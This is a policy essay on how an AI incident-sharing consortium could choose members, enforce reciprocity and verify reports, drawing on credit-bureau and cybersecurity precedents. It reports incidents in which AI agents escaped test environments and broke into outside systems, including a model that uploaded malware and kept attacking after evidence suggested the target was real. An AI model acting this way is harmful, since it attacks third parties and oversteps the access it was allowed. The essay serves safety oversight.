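A consortium for AI incidents could copy several of these features. Applications and the arguments about them are public, although the reports are secret. A rejected applicant learns what it lacks, and the person who vouches stakes their reputation on a named individual instead of a company. But vouching favours people who already know members, and a capable laboratory in Seoul or Nairobi might not know any. The alternative route, through years of public work, reduces this problem for applicants who have the time.

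The list also admitted some of its older members, who came from an earlier list, through a simpler process. In 2014 Solar Designer found it hard to justify the places of two existing members, MontaVista and Wind River. An AI body whose founders write the entry test after joining may end up with the same double standard, unless they have to pass it too.

### SAFE and the AI-ISAC

The draft for SAFE is much broader. According to Axios, it invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", which presumably means they would see at least some of what members see but could not direct the body's work. A firm worried about investigations would still have reason to worry about a regulator's presence, even if the regulator had no vote.

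The Linux Foundation, the open-source non-profit that published the draft, says SAFE should have independent governance and that no vendor or part of the industry should control its findings. The same processes would cover open and proprietary systems. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write the draft. They mostly sell or host the hardware, software and security on which AI runs.

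Some of the companies whose incidents prompted the proposal do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that they still had not joined, and neither had Google or Meta. Microsoft is a member, and Amazon had joined by August, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. So two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members belong to the alliance. SAFE could begin without the other four, but it would then learn about many of the most serious breakouts from victims, outside researchers or the news.

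The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and government partners to join and lists no admission criteria. But Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies, and that some applicants might be unwelcome. A firm that fails this vetting may be in the same position as Qlustar before 2017, with no published standard to work towards.

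The government has not published a membership rule for its planned AI-ISAC. The center's purpose, according to the White House plan quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is to spread threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* shows that existing centers choose their members largely by sector. The aviation center is open to trusted private aviation companies. The health center admits hospitals, insurers and makers of medical devices, among others. Choosing by sector largely replaces a separate test of need, because an airline plainly has a use for warnings about attacks on airlines.

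A center for a technology cannot rely on sector to decide who may join, because banks, hospitals and power companies all use AI. The AI-ISAC's planners could admit the companies that build models, the far more numerous companies that use them, or both. They could also follow the real estate ISAC, whose members include trade associations for hotels, shops and offices, and let existing ISACs join on behalf of their sectors. A warning could then reach thousands of firms while the AI-ISAC dealt with only a few dozen organizations. This arrangement would suit warnings about attackers but would work poorly for discussing why a developer's own agent misbehaved.

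*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also favours broad membership. It drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. For this priority, it calls for trusted systems across AI laboratories, industry and government. The ranking is good evidence that such people want more sharing, but it doesn't show how many of them a consortium should admit.

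### Where the applicant is based

A consortium may reject a firm because of the firm's government rather than anything the firm has done. Members may fear that the government could compel the firm to hand over reports, or that sharing reports with the firm would break sanctions or export rules.

Bodies with less sensitive material can admit members more freely. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, announced in October that it had 305 members, including China's Ant Group. Its standards are public, so members can't leak them. The US standards agency NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply to its consortium but screens and verifies every applicant. It accepts only legal entities, which rules out an independent researcher working alone.

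Governments face the same choice when they cooperate. The think tank IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* notes that the United States and its allies might not want China in their network, despite its importance in frontier AI and its apparent willingness to take part in international governance. A private consortium has an advantage over such a network because it can judge each company separately. Nationality is a crude test of trustworthiness, but it still matters because even a careful firm cannot promise to disobey its government's orders.

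### The case for a small club

One argument for keeping membership small is that incident reports can be dangerous in the wrong hands. A working jailbreak helps attackers, and a frank account of a failure helps rivals and plaintiffs. This argument is hard to dispute for raw reports, but it applies much less to general lessons once the consortium has removed the reporter's name and the technical details needed to carry out an attack.

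Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but some add much more risk than others. In the earlier illustration, a seventh member added about five percentage points to the chance of discovering a flaw and about two to the chance of a leak. If the newcomer is careless and has a 10% chance of leaking a report instead of 2%, it adds nine points to the risk of a leak, slightly more than five careful newcomers would add together. If a leak does as much harm as a missed flaw, the consortium should admit the careful firm and refuse the careless one.

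On the same assumptions, a consortium that admits only careful applicants benefits from new members only up to the nineteenth, which is barely worth admitting. A real consortium's limit could be far from 19, but the example suggests that a consortium of six would gain more from testing applicants' security than from refusing to grow.

Defenders of a small club also expect its members to monitor each other. Six firms whose engineers are in regular contact may well notice a missing report sooner than sixty firms whose engineers don't know each other. But growth can also strengthen the incentive to report, as long as the new members report incidents themselves and don't only read. In the payoff model, each new member that reports makes expulsion a greater loss for the others.

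The last premise is that a few companies hold most of the knowledge worth sharing. This is plausible for knowledge about the abilities of the most advanced models, which few outsiders can study before release. It is less plausible for incidents, because independent researchers discovered some of this year's breakouts before the developers disclosed them, and victims have logs that the developers lack.

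Even if every premise held, a small club would give its members power over everyone else. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, has argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for the rest of the market and so keep their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, and he was discussing standards rather than incident data, but early warning of a flaw is also a competitive advantage. The concern will grow if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with the private standards body that The Information described.

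### The case for wide membership

A consortium can warn a non-member about a flaw without giving it access to everything else, as the Linux list's members do when they publish each flaw after a short delay. Supporters of wide membership argue for admitting every company at risk because many AI systems share the same weaknesses, but that is not quite enough reason to admit them all.

Outsiders also know things that developers don't. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief says that experts from neighbouring fields, particularly cybersecurity, can contribute insights that individual AI companies may lack. This is a better argument for admitting outsiders, because they can't interpret a report without seeing it. But it supports admitting only those with something to add, and a dozen security specialists might be enough.

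The leading companies also have a selfish reason to warn the weakest, since one firm's disaster could lead to restrictions on all of them. The benefit depends on the weak firm acting on the warnings, and a firm with two security engineers may receive 40 a month and read only five.

A large membership is weak evidence that members are committed to sharing, though some supporters take it as a sign of health. When a questioner in Prague suggested that the alliance's members might not be committed to sharing with rivals, Weatherford granted that companies would always ask whether it served their interests, and pointed to how many had joined, according to Tech.eu. But Wang and colleagues' results suggested that firms join broad bodies easily, and a long list of members may consist mostly of firms that read others' reports without contributing their own. A large membership also makes the leading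 developers, which have the most to report, less willing to be frank.

The arguments for a small consortium are mostly about who should see raw reports, while those for wide membership are mostly about who should supply reports and benefit from the lessons. A consortium can satisfy much of both if it gives members different levels of access.

### Four applicants

Some small developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Such a developer would probably fail the Frontier Model Forum's test of scale and might not be able to afford the funding commitment. The small-club argument supports excluding it, because it would bring few reports and perhaps weak security. Under the Linux list's more precise need test, there is good reason to send it some kinds of report but not others. The developer cannot recall copies that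 people have already downloaded, so early notice of a jailbreak would do little for the users of those copies. But if it tests agents, it could immediately use a report on how another company's agent got out of its test environment.

Chinese laboratories are the hardest case. Some of the information that Forum members now share concerns Chinese firms that copy their models, and admitting one of those firms would show it how members detect the copying. But the September advisory from three US agencies named six companies, and a ban on all Chinese laboratories would treat the rest as if they had been named too. The argument for wide membership is also strong here, because an agent that escapes in Shenzhen can attack computers anywhere. Full membership looks unwise for now. A channel limited to urgent warnings about escaped agents, with no access to threat reports, would reveal little and might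 one day be very important.

A cloud provider fits most easily into either kind of body. It deploys models at scale, and it may see an attack spread across many customers who each see only a fragment. Amazon and Microsoft already belong to both the Forum and the alliance. The danger is that a provider could misuse the shared data, since it may host rival developers, sell them security services and build models of its own. The Linux list deals with this by admitting a team instead of a company. Under Solar Designer's policy, members may not pass reports to the rest of their organisation, so Amazon's Linux developers can know about a flaw that Amazon's other businesses do not. An AI consortium could likewise admit a provider's security team and bar its sales staff and model builders.

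An independent evaluator tests other companies' models and usually has no frontier model of its own, so it fails the Forum's capability criterion, even though the Forum requires its members to support third-party evaluations. SAFE would admit it. An evaluator that works with several developers can notice the same failure at two of them, which neither developer could do alone, and it has no competing model to sell. Its contracts may forbid it to share what it finds, so members would have to release it from those terms. It might also become reluctant to criticise companies that control its access to the data. On balance, an evaluator with good security is probably the most valuable outsider a small consortium could admit, and failing a capability test designed for developers is a poor reason to refuse it.

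### Tiered access

The most detailed published scheme for giving members different access comes from Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, a proposal for a charity that would pool safety research. It has four grades of participant:

- Core members, typically frontier AI companies, would contribute substantial original research and get the broadest access.
- Strategic members, such as smaller AI companies and specialist safety organisations, would contribute less and see less.
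- Trusted members, mainly university groups and independent organisations, would offer theory and expertise.
- Observers, including the public and people who work on governance, would receive summaries without the sensitive details.

Members could move up by sharing more or better research. Albert also sorts the material into four levels of secrecy, from public to a protected level usually reserved for frontier companies. The levels are only guidelines, and contributors would keep much of the control over who sees their research.

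The scheme would need changes before it could handle incidents. Albert would let a contributor keep a finding to itself for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely, to preserve its commercial lead. That delay may be tolerable for a research method, but a company running the same faulty test environment needs to hear about an escape within days. A member's rank is also a poor guide to which reports it needs. A university group that studies how agents escape might make better use of an escape report than a core member that runs no such agents, yet the core member would have wider access. For incident data, it would make more sense to base access on the type of report, as with the small developer above, and to let the member that files a report object to particular readers only for a stated reason.

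Tiers can also let some members read reports without helping to run the consortium. For the governments' network, IAPS considers a leadership of permanent members, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating members, with affiliates and observers able to give advice. A private consortium could do something similar. If the Frontier Model Forum kept one director per member company, admitting seven evaluators and small developers as full members would put its six current members in a minority on the board. Those six are much more likely to open the exchange to outsiders who get reports but no vote, although those outsiders would have little say if the founders later decided to exclude them.

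## What members must contribute in return

A firm can pass every admission test and then read everyone else's reports without filing any of its own. A reciprocity rule discourages such free riding by tying access to contribution, and it can take at least five forms:

- In like-for-like exchange, a member sees only the kinds of data that it supplies.
- Under a quota, a member must supply a minimum amount in each period.
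- Under assigned work, a member does jobs for the group, such as testing fixes.
- With tiered access, members that contribute more see more.
- With a fee in place of data, a member pays instead of reporting.

Many bodies combine these forms. The examples below come from lending and computer security, where members mostly share information about others, such as borrowers or attackers, as in the developers' exchange on distillation. This is easier for members to share than information about themselves, so these rules would probably work less well in a consortium for AI incidents.

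### Like for like among British lenders

British lenders pass their customers' repayment records to credit reference agencies, which compile credit files, and look up other lenders' records in return. The Steering Committee on Reciprocity's *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018) sets out the terms, usually summarized as "You get what you give". A lender that reports only its defaults generally sees only other lenders' defaults, and must also report its accounts in good order to see theirs. Access also depends on the product, so a lender that shares its mortgage records but not its credit card records cannot use the pooled data to run its card business.

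A lender must also contribute all the data it has available at its chosen level. Otherwise, it could contribute only a few accounts and still look up millions. But "available" covers only data that the lender itself considers accurate enough, so it could still withhold some records.

The committee can only make recommendations, but the agencies write the Principles into their contracts with lenders and can cut off a lender that refuses to comply.

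The most useful detail for an AI consortium is the rule on extra data about how people use their credit cards. A bank that issues no cards may see this data if it shares records on all its other products, but a bank that has two card businesses and withholds both sets of records may not see it for any purpose. The rule separates members that have nothing to share from those that refuse to share. It would be unfair to treat a firm that runs no AI agents as a free rider because it never reports an escaped one, but a firm that runs thousands of agents and never reports anything deserves more suspicion.

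An AI consortium that used like-for-like exchange would give a member reports of one type of incident, such as escaped agents or jailbreaks, only if the member contributed reports of that type. This would stop a firm from getting sensitive reports in exchange for harmless ones.

Reciprocity has brought most British consumer lending into the system. According to the *Credit Information Market Study* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, about 1,150 firms, each with few loans, share nothing with any agency. The FCA considered making every lender report but decided against it, because a duty that applied only to firms that choose to share would cover about 98% of the agreements that a universal duty would.

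The system has been less successful at combining the records. A lender can satisfy the Principles by sharing with only one of the three large agencies, and the FCA found significant differences between what the three hold. In February 2026 it proposed requiring lenders that share a loan record with one designated agency to share it with all of them. The same problem could arise in AI if the Frontier Model Forum, SAFE and the planned Standards Authority each collect part of the record. A developer could then satisfy the body with the least demanding rules and share very little with the others.

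### How a credit bureau got started

Like-for-like exchange gives nobody a reason to join an empty database. PayNet, a credit bureau for American lenders that finance equipment such as trucks and copiers, had to overcome this problem when it opened in 2001. It sold only to members. To see other lenders' records, a member had to hand over all its own past, present and future contracts, then pay for each file it looked up.

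Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, studied 218 lenders that joined by 2014, using the files of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers. Each lender had turned over its old records, so the researchers could see how it behaved before joining.

The bureau would help each lender lend to strangers, but would also help its rivals identify and approach its best customers. To measure this trade-off, Liberti and colleagues divided the business into markets by equipment type and region, and calculated how often borrowers in each market changed lenders. Where borrowers rarely change lenders, the existing lenders probably know things about them that outsiders don't.

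Lenders joined sooner if borrowers in their own markets already switched often, since those lenders had less to protect. They joined about a year and a half sooner for each standard deviation increase in that switching rate, against an average wait of 5.2 years. Lenders joined later, by about 1.6 years per standard deviation, if borrowers switched often in the markets the lenders might expand into, because they could enter those markets without the bureau's help. Small lenders and specialists, who relied more on private knowledge of their customers, also waited longer.

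The bureau's growth then put pressure on lenders that hadn't joined. Once a competitor had shared a borrower's file, the borrower became 0.7 percentage points more likely to leave a non-member in any quarter, from a base of about 3%. When membership in its markets doubled, a non-member lost about an eighth of its market share, and the proportion of its borrowers behind on payments rose by half a percentage point. Lenders joined sooner when more of their competitors had joined, especially those already losing borrowers.

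This is good evidence that a strict reciprocity rule need not stop a new body from growing. But the sample includes only lenders that eventually joined, so it cannot show how many stayed out for good. A more serious problem in applying the result to AI is that PayNet grew because its members used the shared data to win customers from non-members, which a consortium for AI incidents would forbid as misuse. A developer that stayed outside would miss some warnings and might have more accidents, but its customers might not notice for years. An AI consortium would probably need some other way to get reluctant firms to join.

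A consortium would also need founders willing to contribute before they knew what they would get back. Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined PayNet in its first two years, and these tended to be large firms that lent across many markets. Wells Fargo commented at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith".

PayNet's demand for old records is worth copying, at least in part. Requiring new members of an AI consortium to report their incidents from the previous two years on joining would prevent them from reading the archive and leaving without contributing. But it would also give a developer with embarrassing incidents a reason to stay away or to alter its records before joining.

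### Quotas for attack indicators

The Cyber Threat Alliance has the best-known quota. Four competing security companies formed it in 2014, and it became a formal organisation in 2017. Its members exchange indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as the address of a malicious server or the digital fingerprint of a harmful file.

At first, each member of the Cyber Threat Alliance had to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day. Unit 42's *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* compares this with an expert estimate that attackers produced about a million new pieces of malware a day. By 2017 the Alliance had moved to a points system, which its president, Michael Daniel, described in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). An indicator new to the platform earned five points, and each piece of context,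 such as the suspected attacker or the targeted industry, earned ten. Members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day, although SOCRadar, which joined later, describes the minimum as weekly.

At those rates, a member could meet the quota with 2,000 new indicators and no context, or with 286 that each came with three pieces of context. The system therefore favoured context over bulk and discouraged members from resubmitting what others had already found. A member could still game it by attaching context that was easy to add and of little use. Jenkins (2022), the Alliance's chief analytic officer, noted in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice* that members' automated systems often make no use of the context they receive, which weakens the case for awarding context twice as many points as the indicator itself.

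Members that score above the threshold can see all the shared data, so a member that falls short loses at least some of its access. Jenkins mentions no further penalty. The Alliance also attaches the contributor's name to every submission, so other members can see who is filling their quota with worthless data.

The arrangement works when measured by volume, since members had shared nearly 300 million indicators by the time of Jenkins's talk. No member shares everything, and the Alliance doesn't expect it.

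A second example shows how a strict quota could exclude useful contributors. The anti-malware testing organisation AMTSO runs a shared list of malicious software, and members that want full access are supposed to contribute at least 200 samples a day, or 1,400 a week. According to AMTSO's *RTTL whitepaper* (2025), the list receives about 18,500 new samples a week, so 13 members that just met the quota would supply nearly all of them. The emergency response teams known as CERTs contribute only 225 to 800 a week, which is below the quota, yet AMTSO calls them a vital part of the system. It lets them contribute free of charge without becoming members, and lists their unique samples as one of the benefits of full access.

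### Why quotas fail for a firm's own incidents

Indicators suit a quota because they are plentiful and arrive steadily, and software can count them and recognise duplicates. Attackers create them, so a company can submit many without admitting anything about itself. A developer's own incidents suit a quota less well because they are few and irregular, each needs a person to interpret it, and reporting many makes the developer look bad.

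Suppose a careful developer has 2 incidents in a year and reports both, while a careless one has 20 and reports 10. A quota of 5 reports a year would fail the careful developer, which reported everything, and pass the careless one, which withheld half. If the quota were lowered to 2, the careful developer would pass, but the careless one could withhold 18 incidents and still pass.

No other quota solves the problem, because the number of reports depends on both how many incidents a firm has and what proportion of them it reports. A firm that files two reports may have had two incidents and reported both, or had 20 and reported a tenth of them. Adjusting the quota for size, perhaps by the number of hours each developer runs its agents, would make comparisons between large and small firms fairer, but it would not distinguish a careful firm from a secretive one of the same size. It would also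 give a firm that had few incidents that year a reason to report trivial events as incidents.

Even the Cyber Threat Alliance does not get much of this material through its quota. Jenkins reported that members find it very difficult to share data from their work on customers' incidents, and that some incidents leave no useful indicators. For sensitive information, he recommended small groups whose members trust one another. *Share and benefit* (Reittinger, Grill and Pernul, 2025), which drew on 15 interviews with security professionals, likewise found that organisations prefer to share with recipients they know.

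One of the Alliance's most valuable exchanges would have earned nothing under its points system. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, defenders spent the first few days searching for the e-mails they assumed were spreading it. Daniel told Computerworld Australia that when the Alliance got its members to compare notes, they found that none of them had seen any such e-mails. Similarly, if an AI agent escapes and a rival searches its own logs for the same traces and finds none, that result is useful, and a consortium should give the rival credit for reporting it.

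### A duty to report every event

The main alternative to a quota is requiring members to report every event above a defined threshold. The table compares how this and several other rules would treat the two developers.

| Rule | Careful firm (reports 2 of 2) | Careless firm (reports 10 of 20) | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of five reports a year | Fails | Passes | File trivial reports and keep back the serious ones |
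| Duty to report every event above a threshold | Complies | Breaks the rule ten times | Classify events as too minor to count |
| Null return for each empty quarter | Signs at least two a year | May never have to sign one | File one minor report every quarter |
| Signed statement every quarter that reports are complete | Signs truthfully | Must report the rest or lie | Avoid looking for incidents |
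| Credit for analysis or tests | Earns access through work | Can earn the same access | Offer work in place of an awkward report |

The duty ranks the two firms correctly only if the consortium can discover the ten missing reports. Checking for unreported incidents therefore matters much more than under a quota, where the consortium only has to count reports.

The threshold also has to work for events that do no damage. A threshold based on financial loss would exclude nearly every near miss, including one in which an agent got as far as the last firewall. It would make more sense to base the threshold on what the system did, such as reaching a computer it had no permission to use or obtaining a password nobody had given it. An engineer can check the logs for these actions without having to decide whether the event was serious.

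Members could still disagree about what counts as one event. If a faulty test environment let agents out ten times, a developer might file a single report about the fault without giving the dates. A single report may be reasonable, since rivals mainly need to know about the fault. But the consortium should ask how many times it happened, because otherwise a firm with a persistent problem will look the same as one that had a single lapse.

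A *null return* is a signed statement that a member had no reportable incidents in a period. Without null returns, the consortium can't tell whether a member that files nothing had no incidents, forgot to report them, or is hiding something. Null returns also make withholding harder to excuse. If an unreported incident comes to light, it is harder for a company to claim an oversight when a named executive signed a statement that nothing had happened.

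A null return, though, applies only when a member has reported nothing that quarter. The careless firm in the example files ten reports a year, so it may never have to submit a null return. The consortium can fix this by requiring every member to state each quarter that it has reported all the qualifying events it knows of. In a quarter with no reports, this statement serves as the null return.

The words "it knows of" create a harder problem. If the careless firm noticed only 10 of its 20 incidents, it could report those 10 and sign the statement honestly. A developer that kept poor logs would have less to report and explain, and a cleaner record, than one that searched hard for incidents. To avoid rewarding this, the consortium would have to set a minimum standard of monitoring and ask each member to describe how it searched for incidents before signing. Without these requirements the statement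 would mean little, though they are intrusive for a private body to impose on competing companies.

### Work, fees and partial access

Some organisations with no incidents to report can contribute in other ways. The linux-distros list has technical and administrative tasks for its members. In an AI consortium, a technical task might be to reproduce another member's escape in a separate test environment and check whether the proposed fix works. An administrative task might be to track which members have not yet confirmed that they have applied the fix. The careful developer in the example or an independent evaluator could do either.

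Daniel (2025), in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, argues that companies should share what they can produce better than their peers. This is sensible advice for attack data and supports giving credit for analysis, but it carries a risk for incident data. A large developer could supply excellent research, much of which it would have published anyway, and use the credit to avoid reporting its own failures. A consortium can prevent this by letting members with nothing to report earn access through research or analysis, while never accepting such work in place of a report that is due. The British lenders make the same distinction between a bank that has no credit cards and one that withholds its card records.

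Letting members pay a fee instead of contributing data is simpler to administer but does less for the exchange. British credit agencies have run such schemes for trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later. Any subscriber to an agency's reports could see a summary of how a business had paid its suppliers, without contributing anything. The suppliers who provided this data got none from lenders in return, according to the Steering Committee on Reciprocity. In 2015 the committee agreed to give suppliers that shared their records a summary of the lenders' data. A fee would be even less suitable for AI developers. If a small company could afford it, a large one could buy its way out of reporting for less than it spends on a single engineer. A fee might be acceptable for an organisation that can use general lessons but runs no AI systems. Any consortium will also need money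 to operate.

Partial access can serve the same purpose as the fee without letting anyone pay to avoid reporting. Another of AMTSO's threat lists divides participants into reporters and beneficiaries. Reporters supply samples every day, must meet minimum standards of quantity and quality, and review and challenge one another's submissions. According to AMTSO, beneficiaries, mostly independent laboratories that test security products, can download the data without supplying any. An AI consortium could give evaluators similar access. It could also give organisations that contribute little the general lessons but not the raw reports, much as the British rule lets suppliers see scores and totals but never individual accounts.

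One objection to using reciprocity at all for safety information is that withholding it can harm outsiders. A lender that loses access to credit files will make some bad loans, mostly at its own expense, but a developer that loses access to reports of escaped agents may leave a weakness unrepaired, and its own agent may then attack somebody outside the consortium. Urgent warnings should therefore probably go to every developer that could act on them, including free riders. The consortium could still reserve full reports, technical discussions and test data for members that contribute.

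This concession weakens the incentive to report, because members have less to lose from expulsion if they can still get the most valuable information. In the payoff model used earlier, if even a quarter of each report's benefit reached expelled firms, reporting would be stable only if detection were certain. How the consortium distinguishes urgent warnings from ordinary reports will therefore matter a great deal, and members will have an interest in that decision.

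### What newcomers can offer

Reciprocity tends to favour firms that already have plenty of data to share. The UK government's *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024* (2024) describes how new banks and other lenders struggled to compete for small-business customers. They needed detailed records as well as the credit agencies' scores, but reciprocity governed access to the records. Parliament eventually passed a law requiring designated banks to share them. A new AI developer would face a similar disadvantage if its access depended on how many reports it had filed, since established companies would have years of them.

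The British Principles make some allowance for newcomers. A lender can start using the shared data as soon as it signs a contract to supply its own within three months. If it fails to deliver, the agency may restrict or suspend its access. A new mortgage lender that has agreed to report defaults may well have none after three months, and the Steering Committee on Reciprocity accepts this as a "nil" return. But the lender must already have provided acceptable test files and be able to supply data every month.

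An AI consortium could adapt this quite easily by asking a new developer to run a drill in which staff detect a staged escape and send a written report through the normal channel. Unlike a promise, this would show that the firm could report an incident if it had one. The consortium might also keep newcomers out of the archive until they completed the drill, so that nobody could spend three months reading and then leave. PayNet guarded against this by making members buy files one at a time and preventing bulk downloads.

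Established firms sometimes need time as well. A British card issuer whose systems cannot yet produce the extra card data may use other issuers' data for up to 12 months if a senior executive signs a commitment to supply its own. When a bank that shares all its card data merges with one that does not, the first bank can keep its existing access for up to two years if the merged group commits to full sharing, and for one year if the group refuses. A consortium for AI incidents would need a similar rule for when a member buys a developer that has never reported an incident.

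## Checking that reports are true and complete

A firm that has agreed to report every incident may still describe one wrongly or leave one out, so the consortium has to check for both. Accuracy is easier to check, because a report names a system, a date and a cause, and an auditor can ask for the records behind each. An auditor looking for a missing report has no such starting point and must search everything the member did.

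Checking that a report is complete can take far more work than checking that it is true. In the late summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work for cases in which a model had broken into outside systems. It found four incidents across seven test runs. An auditor would need the records of those seven runs to check Anthropic's account of the incidents, but would have to repeat the entire search, or trust it, to confirm that there wasn't a fifth.

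### What SAFE would require

Under the August draft for SAFE, according to Axios, members would report three kinds of incident:

- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that nobody authorised the activity.

Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes anything when an agent probes a boundary and fails (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). They are also the hardest to check, since a near miss has no victim to notice it.

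The drafters write, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." If an agent attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of a simulation, its developer could offer that as an explanation but would still have to report the attack. This rule is sensible because logs can show which computer an agent reached much more reliably than what the agent believed about that computer. But the third kind of incident partly undermines the rule by making the duty to report depend on what the operator suspects, so an operator that never reads its alarms would rarely have to report such incidents.

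Members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls (the commands it uses to act on other software), and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) adds configurations, model and safeguard versions, approvals, outside services and a complete timeline. SAFE's reviewers would also ask whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undermined a control the developer relied on.

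The draft has five deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe between them.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers if there is a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
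| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Security, legal and investigative constraints can excuse a member from the 30-day deadline, so a member with cautious lawyers might never publish. SAFE would still have the confidential report.

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on whether it runs from the event or from its discovery. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, notified the victims it could reach the following Monday, and published an account on Thursday, July 30. It would have met a four-business-day deadline that ran from discovery, even though the earliest incident dated from April. A deadline that ran from the event would be worse, because a firm that found an old incident would already be in breach and might prefer to keep quiet. SAFE could keep a deadline that runs from discovery and also ask each member when the event happened and why nobody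 noticed it sooner.

SAFE is still a proposal, which the Open Secure AI Alliance lists on its website as a request for comments. The Linux Foundation says SAFE is meant for shared learning rather than blame or enforcement.

### Checking a report against the records

An honest report can still be wrong, especially about causes. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to faulty test arrangements. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the machines online. Anthropic wrote that the models believed the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

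By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the most serious incident, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public library, and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model wrote that harm was more likely but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the company should not have inferred the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

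The dates, targets and methods of attack in the July account mostly proved correct, but a rival relying on its explanation would have checked its own network settings and perhaps left its training unchanged. Nobody could have corrected that explanation from the written report alone, because doing so took the full record, the same version of the model and several weeks of work. This is a good argument for SAFE's long list of evidence. It also suggests that a consortium should treat the cause given in a first report as provisional and require members to revise it.

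Other firms have altered reports on purpose. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2017) studied banks that had to share their ratings of borrowers through a public credit registry. It used the timing of the disclosure to separate manipulation from honest changes of opinion, and found that banks altered ratings before competitors could see them. Banks downgraded good borrowers they had favourable private information about, so that rivals would not try to win them. They upgraded weak borrowers who also owed money to other banks, because a poor rating might have led all the lenders to demand repayment at once.

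These banks complied with a legal duty to share, so counting missing reports would not have revealed the manipulation. They could manipulate the ratings because a rating is a judgement. A developer can just as easily adjust its rating of how serious an escape was, and has similar reasons to do so. The contents of a report, like the threshold for filing one, should therefore be based on the logs. If the consortium also wants a severity rating, it should ask for the one staff recorded at the time, before anyone was thinking about competitors.

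Members could also alter the underlying logs. As an inexpensive precaution, each member can send the consortium a daily *hash* of its logs, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. The hash doesn't reveal the logs' contents, but an auditor can later recalculate it to check that the logs haven't changed. It doesn't prove that the member logged everything.

### Pilots' accounts and flight data

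SAFE's supporters compare it with aviation, but they treat two separate aviation systems as one. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which relies on written accounts from people. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows the same model. He also likened the software that surrounds an AI agent to a flight recorder, but recorded flight data goes through separate programmes from NASA's.

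Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent NASA accounts of their mistakes and near misses since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before adding an account to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, offers a limited immunity. It may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

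- The pilot broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it.

A newsletter item by TinyFish credits this arrangement with more than a million reports and no exposed identities, and points out that SAFE has no legal safe harbour. But the pilots' reports are a poor measure of how often things go wrong, and NASA warns against using them that way. Pilots have more to gain from filing when they think a controller saw their mistake than when they are sure nobody did.

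Flight data can reveal events that pilots don't report. Many airlines routinely download measurements from their aircraft and run software that flags any flight that went outside set limits, for instance by approaching a runway too fast. Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have pooled this data with written accounts from crews in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). A crew's account may explain why an approach was too fast, for example because a controller had asked for a late turn. The non-profit MITRE holds and analyses the pooled data, and airlines can compare themselves with the industry without seeing a named competitor's flights.

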